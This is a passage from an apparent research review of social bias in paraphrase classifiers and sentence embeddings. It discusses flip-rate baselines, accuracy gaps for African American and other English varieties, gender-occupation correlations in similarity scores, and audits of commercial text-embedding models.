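where each v is the vector of the whole sentence. This is similar to measuring how far a word lies along the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues. If every occupation is closer to "a man", the differences between occupations are more informative than any single gap.

The third failure concerns people's own writing. For a variety of English such as African American English, the accuracy gap is

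accuracy gap = share of pairs judged correctly in standard English − share judged correctly in the other variety

The pairs should have the same content in both varieties, or a difference in topic could produce the gap. Researchers also have to decide whether to rewrite one sentence in each pair or both, because a model could do well on one kind of pair and badly on the other. In plagiarism checking, two students may both write in African American English. In a search for duplicate questions, the new question may be in that variety and the existing one in standard English.

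In African American English, for instance, "She been married" can mean that she has been married for a long time and still is. A model that treats it as equivalent to "She used to be married" would reject a true paraphrase and accept a false one. Reporting missed paraphrases and false matches separately, alongside overall accuracy, is useful because the two errors have different effects.

### A shared mention in a bi-encoder

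The following invented calculation shows how mentioning a group could make two different questions look like duplicates to a model.

Suppose the vectors for two questions each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.60, and that the system calls questions duplicates if the cosine is at least 0.65. It correctly keeps them apart. Now suppose both questions mention the same group, which adds the same component of length 0.5 to each vector, at right angles to both originals. The dot product rises by 0.5² = 0.25, and each vector's squared length rises from 1 to 1.25, so

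cosine = (0.60 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.68

The content has become no more alike, but the shared mention has created a false duplicate. If only one question mentions the group, the dot product stays at 0.60 and only one vector gets longer:

cosine = 0.60 / √1.25 = 0.54

A shared component of length a changes a cosine c to (c + a²) / (1 + a²), so in this example any component longer than about 0.38 crosses the threshold. Suppose that mentioning one religious group adds a component of 0.5, while mentioning another, which the model treats as the default, adds only 0.1. The cosine is then 0.68 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. Swapping the groups in both questions therefore changes the model's answer, and the model wrongly merges questions only for people asking about the first group.

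A flip test would miss the problem if the two groups had components of the same length. Both versions of the pair would then have a cosine of 0.68, so the model would give the same wrong answer to both. To detect this, the researcher needs a version of the pair that mentions no group, such as one about "people", or human labels for pairs that differ in content but mention the same group.

Real sentence vectors are unlikely to be this simple. The effect of "Muslim" on a vector may depend on the rest of the sentence, and the component it adds may not be at right angles to the content. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to a cross-encoder, which has no separate vector for each sentence.

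### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

Paraphrase models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to social groups. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) showed this with two tests of BERT. They reversed the order of the sentences in each pair, which should not affect the answer, and they paired sentences with exact copies of themselves.

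| Data used to fine-tune and test BERT | Answers that changed with the order | Identical pairs called non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 3.70% | 2.40% |
| Quora and PAWS | 4.0% | 0.54% |
| Microsoft news | 8.46% | 0% |
| Tweets linking to the same web page | 7.08% | 0% |

BERT reads the two sentences as one sequence, so reversing them gives it a different input. Training it on both orders roughly halved the number of answers that changed on Quora's data. The model trained on Quora's data also gave 30.5% of true paraphrases a higher score than the same question paired with itself. BERT recognised all identical pairs once Chen and colleagues added such pairs to its training data. The training part of PAWS contains some identical pairs, which may partly explain why adding it reduced errors on identical sentences.

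If swapping "women" and "men" changes 4% of a model's answers, this could therefore be gender bias or ordinary instability. A better measure subtracts the effect of a comparable change within a group:

excess flip rate = flip rate when the group changes − flip rate when the name changes but the group does not

A researcher could replace a woman's name with another woman's name, and then with a man's name. If the model's answers change for 11% of pairs with the other woman's name and 12% with the man's name, changing the gender accounts for only about 1 percentage point. The names should be about equally common and split into the same number of tokens, because An and Rudinger's experiments suggest that tokenization affects how BERT treats a name.

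Ribeiro and colleagues measured 11.8% for BERT, which shows how large the baseline can be. Their test wasn't designed to compare social groups, and some of the swaps replaced a famous person with an unknown one. For example, "Nicole Perez" replaced "Hillary Clinton" in two questions about going to jail. Fame, frequency and political associations could all have affected the answer.

The baseline also has to use the same model and the same definition of a change. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a change only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1, which excludes pairs that barely cross the threshold. Under this rule, reversing Quora pairs changed 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. Chen and colleagues counted every changed label and found about 3.7% for BERT and 4.7% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was more stable than BERT in the first study but less stable in the second, so a published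 figure for one fine-tuned model can't serve as the baseline for another.

### What the errors could do to people

Quora says it wants one page for each distinct question, so that readers can find all the answers in one place and writers can reach more readers. The Center for Data Innovation describes how a model trained on Quora's data could send people to a page that already answers their question. The potential harms follow from the errors such a system can make and are not documented cases.

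When a model wrongly marks two questions as duplicates, it sends someone to the wrong answers. If it gives too much weight to a shared mention of Muslims, it might merge "How do Muslim students prepare for exams during Ramadan?" with "How do Muslim athletes train during Ramadan?" The student would get advice about athletic training, and the question about exams might never get its own answers. If the model keeps similar questions about other groups separate, it serves Muslims worse. A model can also miss a real duplicate, which leaves someone without an answer that already exists. This could happen more often to people who write in a variety of English that the model handles badly.

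A paraphrase model may show social bias without changing any yes-or-no decision. Chen and colleagues point out that many applications rank possible matches instead of judging one pair at a time. If mentioning a group moves the best answer from first place to tenth, the reader may never see it, even if the model still labels it a duplicate.

In plagiarism checking, a false match can lead to an accusation. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which most of 15 plagiarism detection tools could not detect paraphrased text, so developers have a reason to add better paraphrase models. Such a model might give two independent essays a high similarity score because both discuss the same minority or use the same uncommon dialect.

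Small differences in error rates matter because a checker makes so many comparisons. Imagine that it compares each of an essay's 100 sentences with 10 million others, a billion comparisons in total. A false match rate of one in 100 million would produce ten matches, and a rate twice as high would produce 20. If the university investigates any essay with more than 15, only the student from the group with the higher rate faces an investigation. (These numbers are invented, and matches in a real essay would not be independent of one another.)

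Software that grades a student's answer by comparing it with a reference answer could give a score that is too low. Suppose the content alone would give a cosine of 0.70, above the threshold of 0.65 in the earlier example. If the student's dialect adds a component of 0.5 that the reference answer lacks, the cosine falls to 0.63 and the software marks a correct answer wrong. The same effect could protect a plagiarist who rewrites a passage from African American English into standard English. The checker would be less likely to find the match, and the original writer would get no credit.

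## Do paraphrase classifiers treat groups differently?

Zhou and colleagues wrote that no research on paraphrase models existed, so they based their warning about these models on studies of word embeddings and BERT. That inference is weak on its own, because bias tests on a pretrained model have been poor predictors of bias in the classifiers developers build from it.

The claim that no research existed is fair if it means studies devoted to the subject. But two benchmarks from 2022, the year the review first appeared, contain relevant results. Both start from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks that includes Quora Question Pairs. One changes the people the questions mention, and the other rewrites the questions in African American English. Both papers report the Quora results alongside those for other tasks and say little about paraphrase models.

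### Changing the people in the questions

Qian and colleagues calculated flip rates for changes of gender, race and age. To train their rewriting program, they had 524 crowd workers produce examples in three steps. One worker marked the words that reveal a person's gender, race or age, a second recorded which group each word refers to, and a third rewrote the text for another group while changing as little else as possible.

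The researchers then used these rewrites to fine-tune BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. The fine-tuned model takes the word to change, the new group and the original text. Given a passage about Queen Victoria, the word "her" and the group "man", it writes about King Victor and changes the pronouns to match. A list of word swaps cannot do this reliably, because "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him". One rule-based program produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", where the fine-tuned BART wrote "his".

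The human rewrites contain mistakes that BART may have learned. Four experts audited 300 of the rewrites, with two checking each one, and flagged 25.7% as incomplete or incorrect. The most common fault among these was a missed pronoun later in the text.

The program altered 20.5% of the pairs in the Quora validation set: 8.3% for gender, 6.4% for age and 5.8% for race or ethnicity. The flip rates cover only pairs that contain words related to these traits, so a flip rate of 6.89% amounts to about 1.4% of the whole validation set.

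The program received both questions as a single text so that it could make the same change in each. For example, it turned "Do women cheat more than men?" and "Do more women cheat than men?" into two questions about "middle-aged women". Qian and colleagues do not report how often the program changed both questions when it should have. If it changed only one, a flip in the classifier's answer could be correct.

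### Rewritten text in pretraining and in fine-tuning

The study also tested whether training on rewritten text makes a model less sensitive to these changes. The researchers pretrained one RoBERTa model on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, and a second model, FairBERTa, on the same text after their program had changed the people mentioned in it. They trained another FairBERTa on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's full 160 gigabytes of training text and compared it with the RoBERTa its developers had released. They fine-tuned each of the four models twice, once on the original Quora pairs and once on rewritten ones.

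| Pretraining text | Flip rate after fine-tuning on original pairs | Flip rate after fine-tuning on rewritten pairs | Accuracy after fine-tuning on original pairs | Accuracy after fine-tuning on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB, original | 6.89% | 3.43% | 91.17% | 91.04% |
| 16 GB, rewritten | 5.61% | 3.34% | 91.22% | 90.93% |
| 160 GB, original | 7.60% | 3.22% | 91.77% | 91.56% |
| 160 GB, rewritten | 5.56% | 2.86% | 91.42% | 91.49% |

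Rewriting the pretraining text lowered the flip rate by 19% in the smaller pair of models and 27% in the larger pair. Rewriting the fine-tuning data lowered it much more, by 50% and 58% in the two ordinary RoBERTa models. After fine-tuning on rewritten data, the flip rates of the two smaller models differed by only 0.09 percentage points, or about seven of the roughly 8,000 altered pairs. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed in any of these comparisons.

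The first two rows come close to a direct test of bias transfer in a paraphrase classifier. The models have the same design and learned from the same labelled pairs, so the difference of 1.28 points should come from pretraining. That difference suggests that the mix of people in the pretraining text affects how a paraphrase model responds to group words, though less than the fine-tuning data do. Steed and colleagues' experiments on occupations suggested the same.

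However, there is only one pretrained model of each kind and size, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the random numbers used in pretraining can alone make BERT models differ in bias. The larger pair showed a similar effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but that comparison is less controlled because different teams trained the two models.

A more serious problem is that the same program rewrote both the training text and the test questions. It tends to produce phrases that people seldom write, such as "middle-aged women" in a question about cheating. A model trained on thousands of these rewrites may give more consistent answers because the phrasing is familiar, which could lower the flip rate after either kind of training without making the model less biased. A test set written by people, or by a different program, would help show whether a lower flip rate reflects less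 bias or familiar phrasing.

Tests of the pretrained models themselves gave mixed results. With 16 gigabytes of text, rewriting reduced the share of association tests with a statistically significant result from 53.5% to 40.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is the ideal score, the gender score barely changed, from 52.3 to 51.9, the race score stayed at 55.0, and the age score worsened from 50.6 to 63.2. A developer relying on CrowS-Pairs would not have expected the improvement on Quora.

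### How many of the flips are bias?

The flip rate measures bias only if the correct answer stays the same after the rewrite. To check this, Qian and colleagues had one expert label 25 rewritten examples from each of five tasks. The expert agreed with the original label for all 25 examples in three of the tasks, but for only 20 of the 25 Quora pairs. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to the amount of sexual content in Quora's questions, which led to bigger changes in meaning, and advise taking the Quora results "with a grain of salt".

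With a sample of only 25, the true share of pairs with a doubtful label could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Even 7% is about as high as the flip rate of ordinary RoBERTa, so in principle most of the flips could be correct changes of answer. That is an extreme reading, since some of the five disagreements may come from labels that were wrong before the rewrite, but the flip rate still can't be treated as a count of errors.

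Of the five tasks, both ordinary RoBERTa models had their highest flip rates on Quora, at 6.89% and 7.60%, compared with 1.02% and 2.55% on sentiment analysis. Paraphrase models may be unusually sensitive to group words, or the correct answer may more often depend on who the questions are about.

The experiment also lacks a baseline, but Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of neutral edits to real Quora pairs offer a comparison. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in a typo, changed 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's. Replacing words with synonyms changed 13.1% and 12.7%, respectively. In one case, the only edit was from "organized" to "organised". These rates leave out small shifts in probability, so the full rates could be higher.

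By that standard, a flip rate of 6.89% for gender, race and age is unremarkable and needs no explanation specific to social groups. The two studies used different fine-tuned models and different pairs, so we can't conclude from these figures that RoBERTa reacts less to group words than to other words.

Finally, the flip rates show that paraphrase classifiers respond to the group a question mentions, but not that they serve any particular group worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats harm to a majority and harm to a minority alike, and for Quora they combine gender, race and age in a single figure.

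### Questions in African American English

The evidence about dialect is clearer because it compares accuracy. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote GLUE tasks using rules for 11 features of African American English. One rule turns "We are better than before" into "We better than before", and another produces sentences such as "He don't have no camera". They also replaced vocabulary using 1,988 word pairs extracted from tweets. They left out GLUE's Microsoft paraphrase corpus because it is proprietary. They later extended the method to 50 varieties of English in *Multi-VALUE*.

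Speakers of the dialect in Atlanta helped design the checks on the rules. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences, and a majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. Speakers also helped create a more reliable test set by approving the program's version of a sentence or writing their own. The Quora part has 5,628 examples, of which speakers approved 2,932 and wrote 2,696.

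The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa on Quora pairs, averaged over three training runs.

| Training questions | Standard English | Dialect grammar only | Dialect grammar and vocabulary | Speaker-checked dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 90.9% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| African American English | 90.3% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Both | 90.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 89.8% |

A classifier trained only on standard English makes about 91 mistakes per 1,000 pairs in standard English and 105 in the dialect version, an increase of 15%. Grammar alone accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 percentage points of accuracy lost, so teaching the model new words would not be enough. On the questions checked by speakers, it makes 108 mistakes per 1,000.

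The last figure is based on 5,628 examples and has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The 90.9% for standard English seems to come from the full set of pairs, not from the same questions, and the researchers filtered out offensive sentences before speakers translated the rest. Some of the 1.7-point difference could therefore reflect a different selection of questions.

Training on both varieties cut the gap from 1.4 to 0.7 points on the program's version and from 1.7 to 1.0 on the speaker-checked one, and lowered performance on standard English by 0.1 points. Much of the disadvantage must therefore come from fine-tuning on standard English alone. The rest could come from pretraining, from rewrites that distort the meaning, or from dialect features the program doesn't produce.

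On GLUE's semantic textual similarity task, the correlation between the model's scores and human scores, multiplied by 100, fell from 89.4 on standard English to 88.5 on the program's dialect text and 88.2 on the version checked by speakers. Training on both varieties gave 89.2, 88.9 and 88.5, respectively.

The caption to these results lists similarity as one of two tasks without a drop, which contradicts the numbers. It may refer instead to the difference between training sets. On the dialect version, the model trained on standard English scored 88.5 and the one trained on the dialect scored 88.3, so training on the dialect alone brought no benefit. The test was also mild, because the program replaced vocabulary in only 2% of the similarity examples, compared with 59% of the Quora ones.

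When a word has several dialect equivalents, the program picks one at random, which matters more for paraphrases than for other tasks. If two questions both contain "sister", one might end up with "sista" and the other with "sis". A person would probably be more consistent, so the program may make some duplicates look less alike than they would in real use.

The program also seems to overuse at least one rule. It applied the dialect's equivalents of "there is" to 63% of the Quora examples but to no more than 4% in any other task, a difference that is hard to explain by the way people write questions. Ziems and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra mistakes are missed duplicates or false matches, and whether the model has more trouble when both questions are in dialect or when only one is.

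### Other varieties, and attempts to close the gap

In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) tested RoBERTa on Quora pairs in four varieties of English, using the later and larger set of rewriting rules. They fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small layers added to a pretrained model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. Their table gives accuracies in standard English of 93.9% for Quora and 90.5% for sentiment analysis. These two figures are almost certainly swapped, since the RoBERTa in *VALUE* scored 90.9% on Quora and 94.6% on sentiment. The gaps below therefore use 90.5% as the Quora accuracy in standard English.

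| Variety of English | Accuracy | Gap from standard English | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 86.8% | 3.7 points | 88.1% |
| Indian | 86.4% | 4.1 points | 87.0% |
| Nigerian | 88.2% | 2.3 points | 88.2% |
| Singapore | 85.2% | 5.3 points | 87.3% |

The gap for African American English is more than twice as large as in *VALUE*, although both studies used the smaller version of RoBERTa. Adapters explain little of this difference, because a fully fine-tuned model did almost as badly, at 87.1%. The size of the gap evidently depends a lot on which rules the program applies and how often.

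The correction is a second adapter, which learns from 1,000 sentences and their dialect versions. Its training reduces the distance between the model's vectors for the two versions:

loss = ‖v(standard sentence) − v(dialect sentence)‖ + adversarial term

The adversarial term trains the adapter to produce vectors that another network cannot distinguish from those of standard English. At test time, the adapter runs alongside a second adapter trained on ordinary Quora pairs, so the developer needs no labelled dialect pairs. The adapter recovered about a third of the lost accuracy in African American English and two-fifths in Singapore English, but little in Indian English and none in Nigerian English.

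Training directly on rewritten Quora pairs worked better for RoBERTa, raising its accuracy in African American English to 89.7% with adapters and 89.6% with full fine-tuning. For BERT, it raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.6% with full fine-tuning. With adapters, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 85.6%, while the correction raised it to 87.0%. The BERT results don't include a score for standard English, so they don't show how large the gap is. Still, the improvement from full fine-tuning suggests that BERT has the problem too.

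Held and colleagues argue that most of the disparity is already in the pretrained model. They point out that RoBERTa's average gap across the GLUE tasks was nearly the same whether they fine-tuned all its weights (8.9 points) or only adapters (8.8 points). This result does not support their claim, because both versions learned the tasks from the same standard English examples, which could equally have caused the gap. The correction is better evidence because it improved accuracy by changing only how the model represents dialect sentences. Some of the errors must therefore come from a poor match between the model's vectors for dialect and standard English.

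Other researchers have extended this work. *DADA* (2023) applied a related method to FLAN-T5, a model that writes its answers as text, and tested it on GLUE tasks in African American English, including Quora. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) improved GLUE results for five dialects without using dialect text when the model runs.

### Rule-written dialect and people's own writing

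All these tests add dialect features to questions in standard English. Ziems and colleagues point out that speakers use more or less dialect depending on the setting, and that linguists have mostly described how they talk, not how they write. Questions rewritten with so many dialect features may therefore exaggerate the gaps.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) compared reasoning questions converted to African American English by rules with versions written by people. The human versions generally lowered the models' performance far more, even when the program inserted as many dialect features as it could. This held for GPT-4o and three other models, but one small model, Phi-3-Mini, did worse on the rule-written versions. People's rewrites apparently contain difficulties that grammar rules and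 word lists miss.

The Quora results don't show which effect is larger. Accuracy was slightly lower on the speaker-checked questions than on the program's, but speakers had approved about half of the checked questions exactly as the program wrote them. Neither set contains questions that speakers of the dialect asked on Quora themselves, which might also differ in subject and tone.

### Missing direct tests

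Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that compares a paraphrase classifier's errors across nationalities or between native and non-native writers of English, and none that tests large language models for social bias when they judge paraphrases. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

Several recent papers study related biases, but not in paraphrase classifiers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studies bias related to the language of the answer when language models judge competing answers to a question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested knowledge and reasoning and found that performance dropped most for Singapore English, which also had the largest gap on Quora.

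Yang's result for bi-encoders is more encouraging. A recent embedding model scored sentences as more similar to their dialect versions than to any of the other rewordings and translations in the comparison. Such a model might recognise a duplicate question in another dialect more reliably than the RoBERTa classifiers did. But the two sentences in every test pair had the same meaning, so the result does not show whether the model can also distinguish different questions.

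Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, used Llama 2 to reword multiple-choice questions in the styles it associates with different genders and ages. BERT's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.2% for the male style, 55.4% for the female style and 54.0% for people under 20. Every style lowered the score, and the male and female versions were almost equal, so much of the drop probably comes from the rewording itself. (The styles are also a language model's idea of how people write, which may be a stereotype.)

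Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that developers test for fairness, but their published selection of Quora tests includes no fairness tests. They did test a BERT model that answers questions about a text, giving it statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asking who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the doctor was a man, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Because the correct answer is known and only the genders are swapped, the errors show the direction of the bias. A similar set of question pairs, with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates for each group, would do the same for a paraphrase classifier.

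## Do similarity scores and sentence embeddings carry stereotypes?

Many systems that compare sentences give a score instead of a yes or no. For example, a search engine ranks pages by similarity, and a plagiarism checker may show a percentage. Scores can reveal a bias too small to change a yes-or-no answer, and researchers have tested these scores for stereotypes more directly than they have tested paraphrase classifiers.

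### Swapping occupations

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed the main test in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. From STS-B, the semantic textual similarity task in GLUE, they took 276 sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman", leaving out any with a second gendered word. They used each sentence as a template, so "A man is walking" also became "A woman is walking" and a version for each occupation, such as "A nurse is walking".

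They then calculated the correlation between each occupation's association gap (woman minus man) and the percentage of women in that job in the United States. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't follow the gender balance of jobs. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the gaps, so even tiny gaps could give a correlation of 1.

The models were cross-encoders fine-tuned on STS-B. The table gives averages over five fine-tuning runs. Accuracy here means correlation with human similarity scores.

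| Model | Weights | Gender correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT small | 29 million | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| BERT medium | 42 million | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| BERT large | 334 million | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| ALBERT base | 12 million | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| ALBERT large | 18 million | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Every model gave sentences about female-dominated jobs relatively higher similarity to sentences about a woman, and model size made no consistent difference. The scores may reflect the fact that most nurses are women, but a system that relies on that average will be less likely to match a male nurse with a description of a man.

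### Changing the pretraining

Webster and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the pattern before fine-tuning. In the first, they continued BERT's pretraining with more dropout than usual. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one association. In the second, they pretrained new models on counterfactual data, made by adding gender-swapped copies to Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the models on the ordinary task data.

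The last column of the table shows how strongly the true positive rate gap in the biographies task follows women's share of each occupation.

| Model | Pretraining | Gender correlation in similarity | Similarity accuracy | Slope in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | original | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| BERT large | more dropout | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| BERT large | counterfactual data | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
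| ALBERT large | original | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT large | more dropout | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT large | counterfactual data | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Counterfactual data removed most of the pattern from the similarity scores with almost no loss of accuracy. BERT's average correlation was 0.06, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.21, so a single fine-tuned model could still have a noticeable correlation in either direction.

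Since the labelled similarity data stayed the same, these results suggest that pretraining affects stereotypes in the finished model. However, the counterfactual models came from new pretraining runs and may differ from the public ones in other ways. Neither method reduced bias in the biographies, and Webster and colleagues note that counterfactual data helped most in tests that used the same word list as the swaps. It made little difference in a test of the pretrained BERT model that used people's names, which were not on the list.

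Fine-tuning brought back some of the bias. The gender correlation started low in all three versions of BERT large and tended to rise as they learned the task, but it stayed lower in the two altered versions. Keeping the first 16 of the 24 layers fixed during fine-tuning reduced the correlation further in the dropout version, while accuracy stayed high.

Kaneko and colleagues also used this similarity test and saw bias fall after mitigation, with some exceptions. One method made the smaller uncased BERT look less biased on every intrinsic test but increased its bias on all three of the study's tasks, including this one.

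The similarity test also agreed most closely with an intrinsic measure, StereoSet. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of the 28 models was 0.53, which means they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. For CrowS-Pairs, τ was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing. A developer choosing a model for sentence similarity might therefore find StereoSet scores useful, but not CrowS-Pairs scores.

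### Differences due to chance

A developer who repeats the same training can get a model with a very different level of bias. D'Amour and colleagues ran the occupation test on 100 similarity models, 20 fine-tuned from each of five pretrained versions of BERT, the same design as in their pronoun experiment. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

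Accuracy and bias were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.21 and a margin of error that extended down to zero. If anything, the more accurate models were slightly more biased. A developer could train several models and keep the least biased one without losing much accuracy.

Because each pretrained version has 20 fine-tuned models, the results can show how much of the variation comes from each stage. D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the differences between pretrained versions with the differences among models fine-tuned from the same version. It would be about 1 if the pretraining run made no difference, and for the gender correlation it was 9.66. The standard formula for 20 models per version then gives

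share due to pretraining = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20) = 8.66 / 28.66 = 0.30

About 30% of the variation comes from the pretraining run and 70% from the fine-tuning run. This estimate is rough because there were only five pretrained versions, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 10% to 80%. The same calculation gives 19% for accuracy, where F was 5.66.

These shares describe only the differences between runs. All 100 models had a positive gender correlation, which could come from the pretraining text, the similarity data or both. Changing the random numbers cannot show which.

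D'Amour and colleagues also compared the scores of the 20 models from a single pretrained version. The main pattern of difference accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, and at its extremes it followed gender stereotypes. Some models treated "man" as contradicting "nurse" or "receptionist", and "woman" as contradicting "mechanic" or "carpenter", while others did not.

Even before fine-tuning, the pretrained versions' combined StereoSet scores varied by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time. BERT and ALBERT differed by at most 0.12 in the occupation test, which is also small compared with the range from 0.3 to 0.7. A published score for one model is therefore weak evidence about another model of the same design.

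### Similarity without labelled data

In the experiments so far, some of the bias could have come from the labelled sentence pairs. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) avoided this by using no labelled pairs. They trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and compared its sentence vectors by cosine similarity, using the same 276 templates and 54 occupations.

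The model's word vectors partly predicted its similarity scores. By the end of training, an occupation's position on the gender direction correlated with its association gap at about 0.6. "Nurse" and "receptionist" leaned female on both measures, and "engineer" leaned male.

The researchers removed gender directions from the word vectors, using the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, to test whether the vectors caused the bias in the similarity scores. Three rounds clearly reduced the average association gap and barely affected the model's ability to predict words, but more rounds began to damage that ability. In the word vectors, the first round reduced the female lean of some jobs but increased the male lean of others, while in the similarity scores it mainly reduced the male lean. This uneven effect, which the researchers could not explain, is a reason to check each group separately after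 a correction.

This is good evidence that associations from pretraining can directly affect similarity scores. However, the model was much smaller than BERT, had an older design, and was not trained to judge sentence similarity.

### Ready-made sentence encoders

Developers often download a bi-encoder or pay for access to one and use it without further training, so any bias in its vectors passes into the similarity scores. *Map of Encoders* (2026) cites reports of social bias in both BERT-type encoders and newer ones based on large language models.

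Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared nine models from companies and research groups, including OpenAI, Cohere and Amazon. They measured whether the vector for each occupation was closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy". Many models associated nurses and homemakers with women, and managers and captains with men.

The size of the gender lean varied between models. In Cohere's model, "homemaker" leaned female by about 0.20, while the largest lean in AI21's model was about 0.035. The direction could also depend on which gendered words were compared. Cohere's model placed "lawyer" and "accountant" closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

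Some of these differences are weak evidence of stereotypes. Llama 2 placed every occupation, including "construction worker", closer to the female words, which suggests a general property of those words' vectors. BERT large placed most occupations closer to the male words. Neither model was designed to produce sentence embeddings. Cosines also span a wider range in some models than in others, so a gap of 0.20 in one model is not necessarily worse than a gap of 0.05 in another. The occupation test of Webster and colleagues avoids both problems by using a correlation, which is unaffected by a constant lean or the overall scale.

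Names can affect embeddings too. In an example from *What is in a name?* (2025), OpenAI's smaller embedding model gave a similarity of 0.826 to two stories that shared names and 0.755 to two that shared a narrative structure. This shows that the names in a text can affect its similarity score more than the events do, although it doesn't show bias against a group. Scores could also differ by group if names from one group have more similar vectors than names from another.

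### A "paraphrase" encoder and job titles

One audit includes a model from the widely used "paraphrase" family of sentence encoders. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, tested Paraphrase Multilingual MiniLM and four other encoders in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In these languages, many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "abogado" and "abogada" for a lawyer in Spanish. The researchers searched a long list of jobs with each form and compared the two rankings:

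overlap = (1 / k) × Σ (number of jobs in the top d of both rankings / d), for d from 1 to k

Here k is the length of the list. If one search ranks three jobs as A, B, C and the other as B, A, C, the overlap is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and two unrelated rankings of a long list score about 0.5 on average. (The paper gives 0.5 as the lowest possible score, but reversing a long list gives about 0.31.)

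The last column of the table shows how well each model ranked relevant jobs near the top, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase Multilingual MiniLM | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Multilingual E5 large | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, larger version | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

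The paraphrase encoder was the least sensitive to gender in every language except German, but it was also the worst of the five encoders at finding relevant jobs. Its low sensitivity to gender is not an advantage if it also misses other differences.

An overlap below 1 does not always indicate a stereotype. The listed jobs were in the masculine form, so a masculine query could match them better because of its spelling alone. The study has no baseline for how much a harmless spelling change affects the overlap. The overlap also doesn't show who gets the worse results.

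The results for "lawyer" are harder to explain by spelling alone. Of the top 20 jobs the smaller E5 model returned for "abogada", eight contained words for associate, assistant or intern, compared with two for "abogado". A woman who searched with the feminine title would see more junior jobs. This query had the lowest overlap of the Spanish queries in that model, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

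### Distillation and an unstable result

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, examined whether the fine-tuning method affects bias. One method trained an encoder to separate relevant text pairs from irrelevant ones. Another, knowledge distillation, trained it to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model.

Yadav used the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues and averaged the cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies within each occupation. Yadav treated a lower average as more bias. The average was 0.776 for the original E5 base model, 0.764 after training on relevant and irrelevant pairs, and 0.599 after distillation. It fell after distillation in all 28 occupations.

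The cosine similarity between two texts depends partly on how large a component the model adds to every text, which may have nothing to do with gender. Suppose one model represents a woman's biography as (3, 1) and a man's as (3, −1), which gives a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8. Another model represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives a cosine of 0. The gender difference is the same in both models, but the first has a larger shared component. Subtracting the average vector removes that component and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both.

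When Yadav re-centred the real vectors in this way, or removed their main directions of variation, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed. The original measure also has no same-gender pairs for comparison. If distillation made all biographies less alike, the average similarity would fall even if a woman's and a man's biographies were no further apart than two women's.

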